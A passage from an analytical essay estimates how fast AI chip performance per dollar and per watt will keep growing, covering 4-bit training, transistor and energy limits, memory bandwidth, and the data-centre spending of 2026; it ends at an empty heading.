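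Google's and Amazon's chips look far better value than Nvidia's. Compared with an H100 at its 2025 price, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, against 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300, an upgraded Blackwell. But Epoch AI prices the Google and Amazon chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its large margin. A shift in spending towards Google's and Amazon's chips could therefore look like technical progress. This has little effect on the quarterly figures. Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.40 a year for all chips and 1.46 a year for the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately.

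The number format matters more. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This cancels the usual doubling of speed when the format is halved, but a chip still scores higher if its speed in a small format more than doubles. The GB300 does so because Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed by half over the GB200, Chu and colleagues report. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter. If it is counted only at the GB200's 16-bit speed, the growth for Nvidia's chips falls from 1.46 to about 1.32 times a year.

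The longer record gives similar numbers. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a factor of 1.32 a year, and that Blackwell continues this trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that release prices double every five years, a factor of 1.15 a year. Dividing their 16-bit performance trend by this price growth gives a factor of about 1.4 a year for performance per dollar. Nesov's 1.4 is therefore defensible, though perhaps slightly high for a developer who stays with 16 bits and slightly low for one who can use smaller formats.

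### What buyers pay

The price of a chip can fall even if its design doesn't change. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on H100s bought about 25% more performance in the last quarter of 2025 than in the first quarter of 2023, or about 8% more a year. Performance per dollar would probably keep growing somewhat for a while even if chip design stalled completely.

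A better chip can also fail to improve performance per dollar if its price is high enough. Using Nesov's figure of $55,000 for a Blackwell package, Rubin's price-performance is worse than Blackwell's if its all-in cost is above $88,000 for 16-bit training, or above about $190,000 for 8-bit training. To stay on the trend of 1.4 times a year, price-performance would have to nearly double over two years. Rubin would then have to cost at most about $45,000 for a developer who trains in 16 bits, which is less than Blackwell did, or $98,000 for one who trains in 8 bits.

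Memory is raising the cost of AI hardware. Epoch AI says high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and demand for it has exceeded supply. Chu and colleagues say the price of ordinary memory has also risen sharply, while long-term contracts keep the price of high-bandwidth memory steadier. According to Nvidia, a Rubin rack holds 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and up to 54 terabytes of ordinary memory, and the maximum ordinary memory per general-purpose processor is three times that of the previous generation. Chip prices include high-bandwidth memory but not ordinary memory, which is part of the server. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* cautions that its prices exclude servers, networks and buildings, so the trend in chip prices can look better than the trend in the cost of a working cluster.

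Rental prices cover the whole system, but they vary too much to settle whether chips have stopped improving. *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026), a product comparison by the analyst firm Signal65, lists hourly prices for one B200 of $3.50 at Vultr, $5.89 at RunPod and $14.00 at Oracle. At 40% utilisation, the run of 3.7e26 FLOP worked out earlier for the largest systems of early 2025 would cost about $390 million at the lowest price and about $1.6 billion at the highest. Large developers negotiate their own contracts and would pay neither price.

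In the same comparison, AMD's rival chip, the MI355X, is 39.6% cheaper on average, but the two averages include different providers. At the two companies that rent out both chips, it is 26% and 39% cheaper. This competition could push prices down even if no chip got faster, but one month of prices isn't enough to tell whether that is already happening.

### Memory bandwidth and racks

Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, as Dettmers says. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which means it grows by a factor of about 1.23 a year, compared with 1.62 for 16-bit speed. Bandwidth has grown faster in newer chips. The B200 delivers 8 terabytes a second, and Nvidia now specifies 19.2 for Rubin, 2.4 times as much in two years. In February 2026 Nvidia was aiming for 22, but Chu and colleagues expected memory makers to fall short and the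 first chips to get about 20.

Whether memory is fast enough depends on how many operations the chip can do in the same time. For every thousand operations at 16 bits, memory can deliver 2.4 numbers on the H200 (an H100 with faster memory), 1.6 on Blackwell and 2.4 on Rubin, so Rubin returns to the H200's ratio. At 8 bits, the format in which Rubin's arithmetic improved most, the figures are 2.4, 1.6 and 1.1, so this is also where memory has fallen furthest behind.

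This may do little harm to the main part of training, because large matrix multiplications use each number many times after fetching it. It matters more when a model generates text, which models do a great deal during reinforcement learning. The more of a run a developer devotes to reinforcement learning, the more weight bandwidth should get relative to peak speed. The choice of measure can change the growth rate considerably. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year on an index that includes memory and the links between chips, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

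A rack of 72 Rubin packages reaches 2.9e17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, compared with 1.8e17 for 72 GB200s. This is a gain of 1.6 times, the same as per package. The links between packages are about 1.7 times as fast, so their speed has increased at least as much as that of arithmetic at 16 bits, but less than at 8 bits. The rack's name has caused confusion because Nvidia first called it NVL144, counting dies, and then renamed it NVL72, counting packages. The new name doubled the performance of "one GPU", although the rack itself didn't change.

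Nvidia claims that Rubin racks can train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many chips as GB200 racks. This is the seller's own projection. The fourfold gain is larger than even the 3.5-fold rise in 8-bit speed, so Nvidia must also be assuming better utilisation or a smaller number format.

### A verdict for each measure

| Measure | Recent growth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per package | 1.4 times a year at 16 bits, H100 to Rubin | Still improving, with half of the fourfold gain due to the second die |
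| FLOP/s per die | 1.2 times a year at 16 bits, H100 to Rubin | Much slower than before 2022, but not stalled |
| FLOP/s per dollar | 1.3 times a year at 16 bits, 1.49 on Epoch AI's measure, 2023 to 2025 | Still improving, and no peak in 2018; Rubin's price will decide whether it continues |
| FLOP/s per watt | 1.3 times a year at 16 bits from the V100 to the B200, then about 1.0 to Rubin | Stalled at 16 bits in the newest generation, still improving at 8 |
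| FLOP/s per rack | 1.3 times a year at 16 bits, GB200 to Rubin | Improving |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.55 times a year, B200 to Rubin | Faster than its long-run trend, but behind 8-bit arithmetic |

For a developer with a flat budget, the evidence up to the end of 2025 fits hardware efficiency growing 1.3 to 1.5 times a year. For a developer short of power, the figure is lower, close to 1.0 for the latest chip generation if it trains in 16 bits and about 1.4 if it trains in 8. The stall that Dettmers describes therefore affects only some developers, and they can escape it for one more generation by switching to 8-bit training.

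## Estimating the gains that chips still have to give

If the large gains since about 2018 came from one-off features that are now used up, as Dettmers argues, past growth rates are a poor guide to the next few years. But the features he lists differ a lot in how much more improvement they allow.

### What the features on the list do

Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers lets a chip fetch twice as many numbers over the same wires, and the circuit that multiplies them takes up much less space. The moves to 8 and then 4 bits each halved the size of the numbers again, which leaves little room for further halving.

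Tensor Cores save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. For every instruction, a processor has to fetch it, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction in a 2023 conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*. By his figures, when one instruction did a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 picojoules, the overhead was 2,000% of the useful work. In Tensor Cores, one instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers, and the overhead fell to 22% at 16 bits and 16% at 8 bits. Removing the last 16% would save only about a seventh of the energy, so this source of gains is nearly exhausted.

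High-bandwidth memory fits the label "one-off" less well. Moving the memory next to the processor was a single step, but manufacturers have kept improving the memory since, and its bandwidth more than doubled from the B200 to Rubin. The TMA, which moves data for the computing cores, fits Dettmers's description better, because once it has taken over that work, a better TMA can relieve the cores of little extra work.

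### Nvidia's account of a thousandfold gain

Dally also split a thousandfold rise in the inference speed of Nvidia's chips into its sources. The speed rose from 4 trillion operations a second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. In a later talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he extended the account to the B200, which is five times as fast as the H100 when it uses 4-bit numbers. The table shows each source's share of the logarithm of the gain.

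| Source | Gain, K20X to H100 | Share | Further gain to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | 16 | 40% | 2 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 37% | none |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 13% | 1.2 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 10% | none |
| A second die | none | 0% | 2 |

Sparsity means the chip skips multiplications by zero, which doubles its speed if half the numbers in a matrix are zeros. The H100's usual figure of 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits doesn't include this speedup, so sparsity didn't contribute to the growth rates for training given earlier.

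The table supports Dettmers more than one might expect, given that it comes from a company that sells chips. Number formats and instructions accounted for more than three quarters of the gain up to the H100, and smaller transistors contributed about 10% a year.

Still, this division of the gains is an engineer's rough estimate, and it probably understates the repeatable ones. Smaller transistors explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the eightfold rise in 16-bit speed from the V100 to the H100, which leaves a factor of 3.2. The H100 draws twice the power, which could explain a factor of two, and the rest must come from larger Tensor Cores and other design work. Dally puts the gain in efficiency up to the B200 at 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, and a developer who is short of power gets only the efficiency gain.

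In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own write-up of the 2023 talk, Merritt reports Dally as saying that each new processor now needs new inventions, whereas engineers a generation ago could rely on transistors getting smaller. Dettmers has a similar view of the past, but he and Dally disagree about whether the inventions will keep coming, and a list of used-up features can't settle that. One idea Dally listed in 2023 was a separate scale factor for each short run of numbers, and the 4-bit format on Nvidia's Blackwell chips works in much this way.

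In 2024 the company's head of research expected another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but he gave no date. Over ten years, that would be a factor of 1.26 a year. Because he works for the company, his forecast is better treated as a target.

### How far number formats can shrink

As in multiplication by hand, the work a chip does to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so halving the bits cuts it to about a quarter. In Dally's figures for an old manufacturing process, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. The work of adding and moving numbers falls only in proportion to their length. In practice, designers have mostly doubled the speed with each halving. Blackwell is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the GB200 version doubles its speed again at 4 bits.

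A 4-bit number has only sixteen possible patterns. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, these stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The numbers in a model cover a much wider range, so each block of sixteen numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage needed to 4.5 bits per number. A 2-bit number would have only four patterns, and the same scale factors would add a quarter to its size, compared with an eighth for a 4-bit number.

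Dettmers bases his claim that 4 bits is the limit on Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022), *The case for 4-bit precision*. They took trained language models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), rounded the parameters to between 3 and 8 bits, and ran more than 35,000 tests. They wanted to know how best to use a given total number of bits, for instance on a model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each or one with 60 billion at 4. For a given total, accuracy improved as the bits per parameter fell to 4 and got worse at 3, where the largest models in two of the model families did little better than chance.

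The inputs stayed at 16 bits. The saving came from loading fewer bits, since a GPU takes over 100 times as long to load bits as to calculate with them. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding only the parameters during training saves no computation, because GPUs need both numbers in a multiplication to be in the same format. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer also said their result applied only to the methods of the time, and thought other methods might work below 4 bits.

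Kumar and colleagues studied training itself. They trained 465 small language models in formats from 3 to 16 bits and fitted a formula in which fewer bits act like fewer parameters:

effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits/γ))³

Here γ is a constant that they fitted to the results, and the cube is there because rounding affects the parameters, the intermediate results and the attention mechanism. They assumed that the cost of training is proportional to parameters × data × bits. Under that assumption, training at 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of a fixed budget, whatever its size. Below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to do equally well. Going from 4 bits to 2 at best halves the cost of each operation, so training would cost more overall.

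The experiments were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the fit used integers, which lose more accuracy at 4 bits than the floating-point numbers that developers use. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best trade-off between cost and performance for floating-point numbers at 4 to 8 bits, and finds that the best precision rises with compute, so the largest runs would gain the least from 4 bits. The theory is unsettled, though. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a mathematical study of a simplified training method, concludes that low precision need not set a lower limit on the error, but that where the rounding happens changes how fast the error falls as compute grows.

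### Training in 4 bits

The best test so far of long 4-bit training runs is Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) mostly in 4 bits, and trained the same model in 8 bits for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss, which measures prediction errors, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two models scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test (62.58% in 4 bits and 62.62% in 8 bits), but the 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding.

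Training broke down when all the linear layers (the big matrix multiplications) ran in 4 bits, so Nvidia kept 16% of them at 16 bits, along with the attention calculations and some other parts.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best techniques developed since then. When they kept the last 15% of the layers in 16 bits, the final loss was less than 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and less than 0.81% higher for one with 30 billion. When they put every layer of the smaller model in 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of the methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, so short trials are a poor guide. They write that there is "still no definitive solution". *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) claims in its subtitle to have closed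 the gap to 16 bits. It uses a coarser 4-bit format than Nvidia's.

The exceptions matter a lot for speed. Suppose 16% of the work has to stay in a longer format and the other 84% runs in 4 bits. The time per step is then the sum of the times for the two parts, each found by dividing the part's work by the chip's speed in its format. The table compares the result with a run entirely in 8 bits, using each chip's peak speeds given earlier.

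| Chip | Sensitive layers at 16 bits | Sensitive layers at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1.35 times as fast | 1.7 times |
| GB300 | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Rubin | 0.9 times | 1.7 times |

On Rubin, 4-bit training with the tested recipe would be slower than plain 8-bit training, because the chip is so much slower at 16 bits that the few layers kept at that precision would take up most of the time. Developers would have to move these layers to 8 bits, an option that Nvidia's report recommends but that Nvidia did not use in its main run. Fewer layers might also need the extra precision. In a shorter test, training stayed stable with only four of the ten protected blocks at 16 bits, and Rubin would then be about 1.3 times as fast as with 8-bit training.

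Making up for the higher loss also takes compute. According to a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, loss falls by about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law. At that rate, making up for a loss that is 1.5% too high takes about a third more compute, which would cancel the gain in the first cell of the table. Large models may need even more, because they have less avoidable loss left to remove. However, Nvidia found that switching to 16 bits near the end of training removes most of the gap in loss.

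Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training could therefore increase training compute, counted in operations, by a one-time factor of about 1.7. Whether frontier developers can achieve this gain is uncertain, because the 12-billion-parameter run took only about 7e23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 1/500 of what the largest systems of early 2025 could do in one run.

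### Smaller transistors

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu estimated when GPUs would stop getting faster. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress. They then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors can't shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, about the size of a silicon atom, and most of their estimates for the limit are below 3 nanometres. The number of cores can keep growing for a few years after transistors stop shrinking, until each core has as few transistors as it can work with.

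Repeating the calculation a thousand times with different limits gave median dates of 2030 for transistors to stop shrinking and 2033 for core counts to stop growing. GPU progress stopped between 2027 and 2035, at a speed of 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic.

That speed isn't a limit for AI training, because the model leaves out Tensor Cores, smaller number formats and stacked chips. The dates are more useful, but they are for speed, not cost. The authors said in a reply to a reader of the LessWrong version, *Predicting GPU performance*, that they had wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

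The chip industry's own roadmap, the IRDS, also projects limited further shrinking. According to Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, its 2022 edition projects that the smallest dimensions on a chip will stop shrinking around 2028. The gate pitch, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates, falls from 48 nanometres in the 3-nanometre generation to only 38 by 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, a given area would hold 1.6 times as many transistors after about fifteen years, a gain of 3% a year.

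For a developer with a fixed budget, the price of a transistor matters more than its size. Asterisk reproduces estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. This may be the best argument for Dettmers's position, though he doesn't make it. If transistors get no cheaper, a dollar can buy more computation only if each transistor does more computation or another part of the chip's price falls, such as packaging or Nvidia's margin. At 16 bits, Rubin does hardly more computation per transistor than Blackwell. Yet nearly all of the thousandfold gain came after 2011, so rising transistor costs have not stopped price-performance from improving so far.

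### Energy per operation

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient ordinary chips can ever become. They added up the two main ways in which an operation uses energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

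The estimate draws each quantity at random from a range between the best that physics seems to allow and something near current practice. The central result is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. The conversion to 16 bits assumes that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, and gives 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the limit could be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

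If efficiency kept improving 1.3 times a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would take 14 years to reach a limit of 40 times the H100's efficiency and 20 years to reach a limit of 207 times. Physics therefore won't stop efficiency from improving before 2030. But Ho and colleagues reach their high figure partly by allowing much shorter wires and lower voltages than the industry plans. Their formula gives only about 11 times the H100's efficiency if wire lengths and voltage stay at the roadmap's values for the 2030s, capacitance doesn't improve, and the number of wires is in the middle of their range. That is an improvement of 1.17 times a year from 2022 to 2037.

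The bound also leaves out reversible computing, in which a chip recovers most of the energy it puts into its transistors. Ho and colleagues think such a change would be necessary only for training runs beyond about 1e35 FLOP, hundreds of millions of times as large as those of early 2025.

Electricity is a small part of the cost for a developer limited by money rather than power. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices.

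### Memory

Asterisk reports that computing speed rose 90,000-fold in twenty years, or 1.77-fold a year, while memory bandwidth rose 30-fold, or 1.19-fold a year. The article used this gap to forecast a sharp slowdown. The gap comes from the distance data has to travel, as Dettmers says, and moving data that distance also takes energy. According to figures in Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, while an operation on it takes 0.15. A chip therefore has to use each number about 500 times before the arithmetic uses as much energy as the fetch.

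Training can do this because it consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Suppose the chip holds a square block of results, s numbers wide, and updates it by fetching one column and one row at a time. Each step fetches 2s numbers and does 2s² operations, so the chip does s operations per number fetched. To run at full speed, Blackwell needs about 600 operations per number at 16 bits, and Rubin needs about 900 at 8 bits. If arithmetic gets twice as fast and memory doesn't, the block has to be twice as wide, and storing it takes four times as much memory on the chip. This is one way to see why Dettmers expects memory to crowd out everything else.

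The memory needed is not yet a concern. A block 900 numbers wide takes about 3 megabytes at 32 bits per result. If arithmetic speed and bandwidth keep growing at their long-run rates of 1.62 and 1.23 times a year, the block would need about nine times as much memory after four years, or 30 megabytes. Real chips need more than this because they divide the work among many cores, but the limit sets in gradually. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* examines a separate limit, imposed by the links between chips.

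Bandwidth could also rise faster if manufacturers stacked more layers of memory, but heat makes this difficult. Asterisk explains that hot memory loses its data sooner, so the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat. In 2023, Asterisk wrote that stacks were unlikely to go beyond twelve layers.

### New chip designs

When a single die can't get any bigger, designers can put several in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell. Its two dies are each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, and a fast link lets software treat them as one chip. A package with four dies would be about twice as fast as one with two, but the buyer would pay for twice the silicon. Performance per dollar would improve only because the dies share parts and fewer links are needed between packages.

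Stacking transistors is a more promising way to cut costs, if manufacturers can do it without repeating every production step for each layer. Asterisk published a forecast of at least a tenfold increase in density by 2030 from stacking and advanced packaging, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite an estimate of 20 to 100 times in the long run. But the heat from every layer has to leave through the same area. Ten times as many transistors can't all run at today's speed unless each uses much less energy, so slow progress in energy efficiency would limit the gain from density.

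Asterisk also allowed up to a tenfold speedup from chips specialised for AI. Much of this has probably already happened, since a GPU that spends only 16% on overhead leaves a specialised chip little waste to remove. Dally describes an experimental inference chip that does 95.6 trillion operations per joule, against the 9 trillion he gives for an H100. However, it works in 4 bits instead of 8, half of its input numbers are zeros, and it runs at a very low voltage. Chips run more slowly at low voltage, and this one's clock speed varies more than elevenfold over its voltage range. A developer would have to buy many more of these chips to get the same speed, which might suit one with plenty of money but little power.

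Linking more chips closely together leaves peak speed per dollar unchanged or slightly worse, so any gain comes from higher utilisation. The GB200 rack, for example, links 72 packages, while a standard H100 server links eight.

### A range for the years to 2030

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. It finds that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for GPUs common in AI research and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs, which is growth of 1.40 and 1.26 times a year. Recent growth at 16 bits, about 1.3 times a year, lies between these rates. Growth in a fixed number format will probably be slower in the years ahead, because transistors will shrink more slowly and memory has become expensive. Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit training could make up for this for a while. Its 1.7-fold gain, spread over four years, would contribute a factor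 of 1.14 a year.

| Case, 2026 to 2030 | Growth per year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors improve at Dally's past rate and nothing else does | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Price-performance slows to the recent rate per die, no 4-bit training | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| The same, with 4-bit training | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Price-performance keeps its recent rate, with 4-bit training | 1.5 | 4.9 |

Even without better transistors, falling prices could give buyers a gain similar to the lowest case, as they did with the H100. Dettmers's claim implies growth of 1.0, which would require design, manufacturing and prices to all stop improving at once. That could happen for a year or two if demand keeps prices high, but it seems unlikely to last until 2030.

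A reasonable range for the gain is therefore 1.1 to 1.5 times a year, with about 1.3 as the best guess. A developer short of power should expect the lower half of the range, since Rubin brought almost no gain per watt at 16 bits and the improvements in wires and voltages on the roadmap allow only 1.17 times a year. A developer who still trains in 16 bits can add a one-time gain from moving to 8 bits. After 2030, 4-bit training no longer adds to the gain, and the range falls to 1.1 to 1.3 times a year unless stacking or some new feature replaces that contribution.

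## Estimating how long more spending and more chips can replace better ones

If chips stop improving, a developer can still double its computing power by buying twice as many. This takes twice the money, twice the electricity and twice as much of the chip factories' output. Growth can continue until money, electricity or chips run short.

### The cost of the largest training systems

*Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of a leading training system in 2024, with 100,000 H100s, at $4–5 billion. Its example for 2026 is OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell packages at a cost of $22–28 billion. Between the two, the cost grows by a factor of about 2.35 a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

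Those costs assume that computing keeps getting cheaper. The last column of the table gives the cost of the same systems if the price stays at Blackwell's level, about $22,000 per 1e15 FLOP/s. The figure for computing power in 2030 assumes that Nesov's growth rate continues.

| Year | Computing power (FLOP/s) | Cost on trend | Cost if chips stall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1e20 | $4–5 billion | the same |
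| 2026 | 1.1e21 | $22–28 billion | the same |
| 2028 | 1.5e22 | $140 billion | $330 billion |
| 2030 | 1.9e23 | $770 billion | $4.2 trillion |

Nesov calls $140 billion "borderline plausible" and thinks $770 billion probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. When a reader asked what revenue would justify such sums, he compared AI with the products of today's technology giants, where something mildly useful to everyone in the world earns a company on the order of $100 billion a year. He expects the winning AI companies to earn about that much if AI doesn't get much better. Each could then afford a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings and power. If AI does get much better, the comparison is with some part of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year, so the limit on spending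 would be far higher.

His expectation that growth will fall from 3.55 to 1.4 times a year therefore depends on a forecast of what AI will earn. He also doubts that budgets would recover quickly from a disappointment. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, only three to four times as much.

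The cost figures are probably too low, because they include little for buildings. In a separate post, Nesov estimates that the buildings, power equipment and cooling at Abilene cost $15 billion, which brings the site's total to $40–45 billion. He guesses that people leave these costs out because buildings last much longer than chips. But a developer whose next system needs several times as much power can't put it in the old building, so it has to pay for a new one in full.

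### Shrinking margins and growing output

One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected Nvidia's shrinking profit margin to make data centres 30–60% cheaper by 2030. Nesov first allowed for a saving of up to 60%, but later put the margin at about 25% of the cost of a data centre, because much of the rest goes on networking, buildings and other equipment. Eliminating the margin entirely would let the same budget buy a third more computing, equal to about ten months of progress at 1.4 times a year. This might be the only gain left for a developer whose budget is flat and whose chips have stopped improving.

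Another commenter pointed out that developers could avoid the margin by designing their own chips, as Google does. Nesov answered that they would then spend the same amount and get more computing. His $140 billion system would be larger, but there would still be no $770 billion system in 2030, so the slowdown afterwards would look even sharper.

In reply to the argument that chip production would keep growing after budgets level off, Nesov said that the cost of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, probably won't fall per unit of area because they are getting more complicated to produce. Extra supply helps a developer short of money only if it lowers prices. It might well do so after a stall, since factories that kept expanding while budgets stood still would have to compete for buyers. Most of the benefit would then come from reducing the same profit margins, so it would be wrong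 to count lower margins and growing output as separate gains.

### How lead times slow investment

Edelman and Ho expect spending to slow before it reaches any fixed limit. Because nobody knows whether a thousandfold expansion would pay off, they expect investors to go in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold, and to see what each one earns before paying for the next. As evidence, they cite the disbelief that met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024.

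Bigger steps also take longer. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a much larger expansion needs new buildings, power plants and eventually chip factories.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
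| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Edelman and Ho use this to estimate that lead times grow by a year for every tenfold increase in scale. They apply the estimate to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. If this stock kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

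The result makes sense if the delays add up, because each expansion starts only after the results of the last one are in. A single two-year delay wouldn't explain the difference, since a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold steps from $15 billion. Suppose growing 2.2-fold takes one year now, two years once the stock is ten times as large, and three years once it is a hundred times as large. The stock then grows about 1.5-fold a year at $150 billion and 1.3-fold a year at $1.5 trillion, and the total delay on the way to a trillion dollars is just under five years.

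The size of the effect is uncertain. According to a later passage, each tenfold step might add "4 months instead of 8 months". In the same calculation, adding eight months per step would delay the trillion-dollar stock by about three years, while adding four would delay it by about a year and a half.

Edelman and Ho also give reasons why the mechanism might matter less. xAI built Colossus, its first large cluster, in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, a government could force projects to move faster, and robots might speed up construction. Investors might also learn to predict returns from benchmarks without waiting for the product.

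A chip stall would make lead times matter sooner. The table is in dollars, and the same computing power would cost more after a stall, so a developer would reach the rows with long lead times while using less computing power. The 2028 system from the earlier table would cost $330 billion instead of $140 billion, which puts it at the level where Edelman and Ho think the industry needs new chip factories.

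So far, construction hasn't slowed more than Edelman and Ho expected. Epoch AI now finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in about 2.1 years, at the fast end of the table's range. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to reach the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That is two and a half times the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre in November 2026.

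### What companies spent and promised in 2026

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from company results that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, so their spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach a trillion dollars, about 1.4 times what they plan to spend in 2026.

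The bank UBS forecasts a sharper slowdown after that. It expects worldwide AI investment of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027*. Growth would fall from 40% in 2027 to 7% in 2028, at the early end of the period in which Nesov expects funding to level off.

Even before 2028, total spending grows more slowly than the 2.35 times a year that Nesov projects for the leading system, so that system must take a growing share of the total. On UBS's figures, the $25 billion system of 2026 equals about 2.5% of that year's investment. A $140 billion system in 2028 would equal 9%, and building the same system with stalled chips would take 22%. These shares are somewhat too high because companies can spread the cost over more than one year. The industry seems able to afford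 the 2028 system even after a stall, but not the $4.2 trillion system of 2030.

SpaceX, whose AI business runs Colossus 2, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. The 2027 figure is twice what Nesov thought borderline for the leading system of 2028. Not all of that would go to SpaceX's own models, since it also sells computing to other developers.

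#### Where the money comes from

The largest companies have paid for their data centres out of their own earnings, but they can't do so for much longer. In the first nine months of 2026, the four firms' investment rose 93% while their operating cash flow rose 24%, according to the Turkish news article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Investment now almost equals operating cash flow, so if outside investors stopped lending, spending could grow only about as fast as that cash flow, by a factor of roughly 1.2 a year.

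The credit-rating agency Moody's thinks most of the big companies can take on more debt, but warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually hold back their spending. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, an Italian article on its report, says that five of them had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026, plus $2.8 trillion of commitments mostly not included in that debt.

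Shareholders have become less patient too. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Shareholders worried mainly about slower growth in its search business, which helps pay for the data centres.

#### What the developers earn

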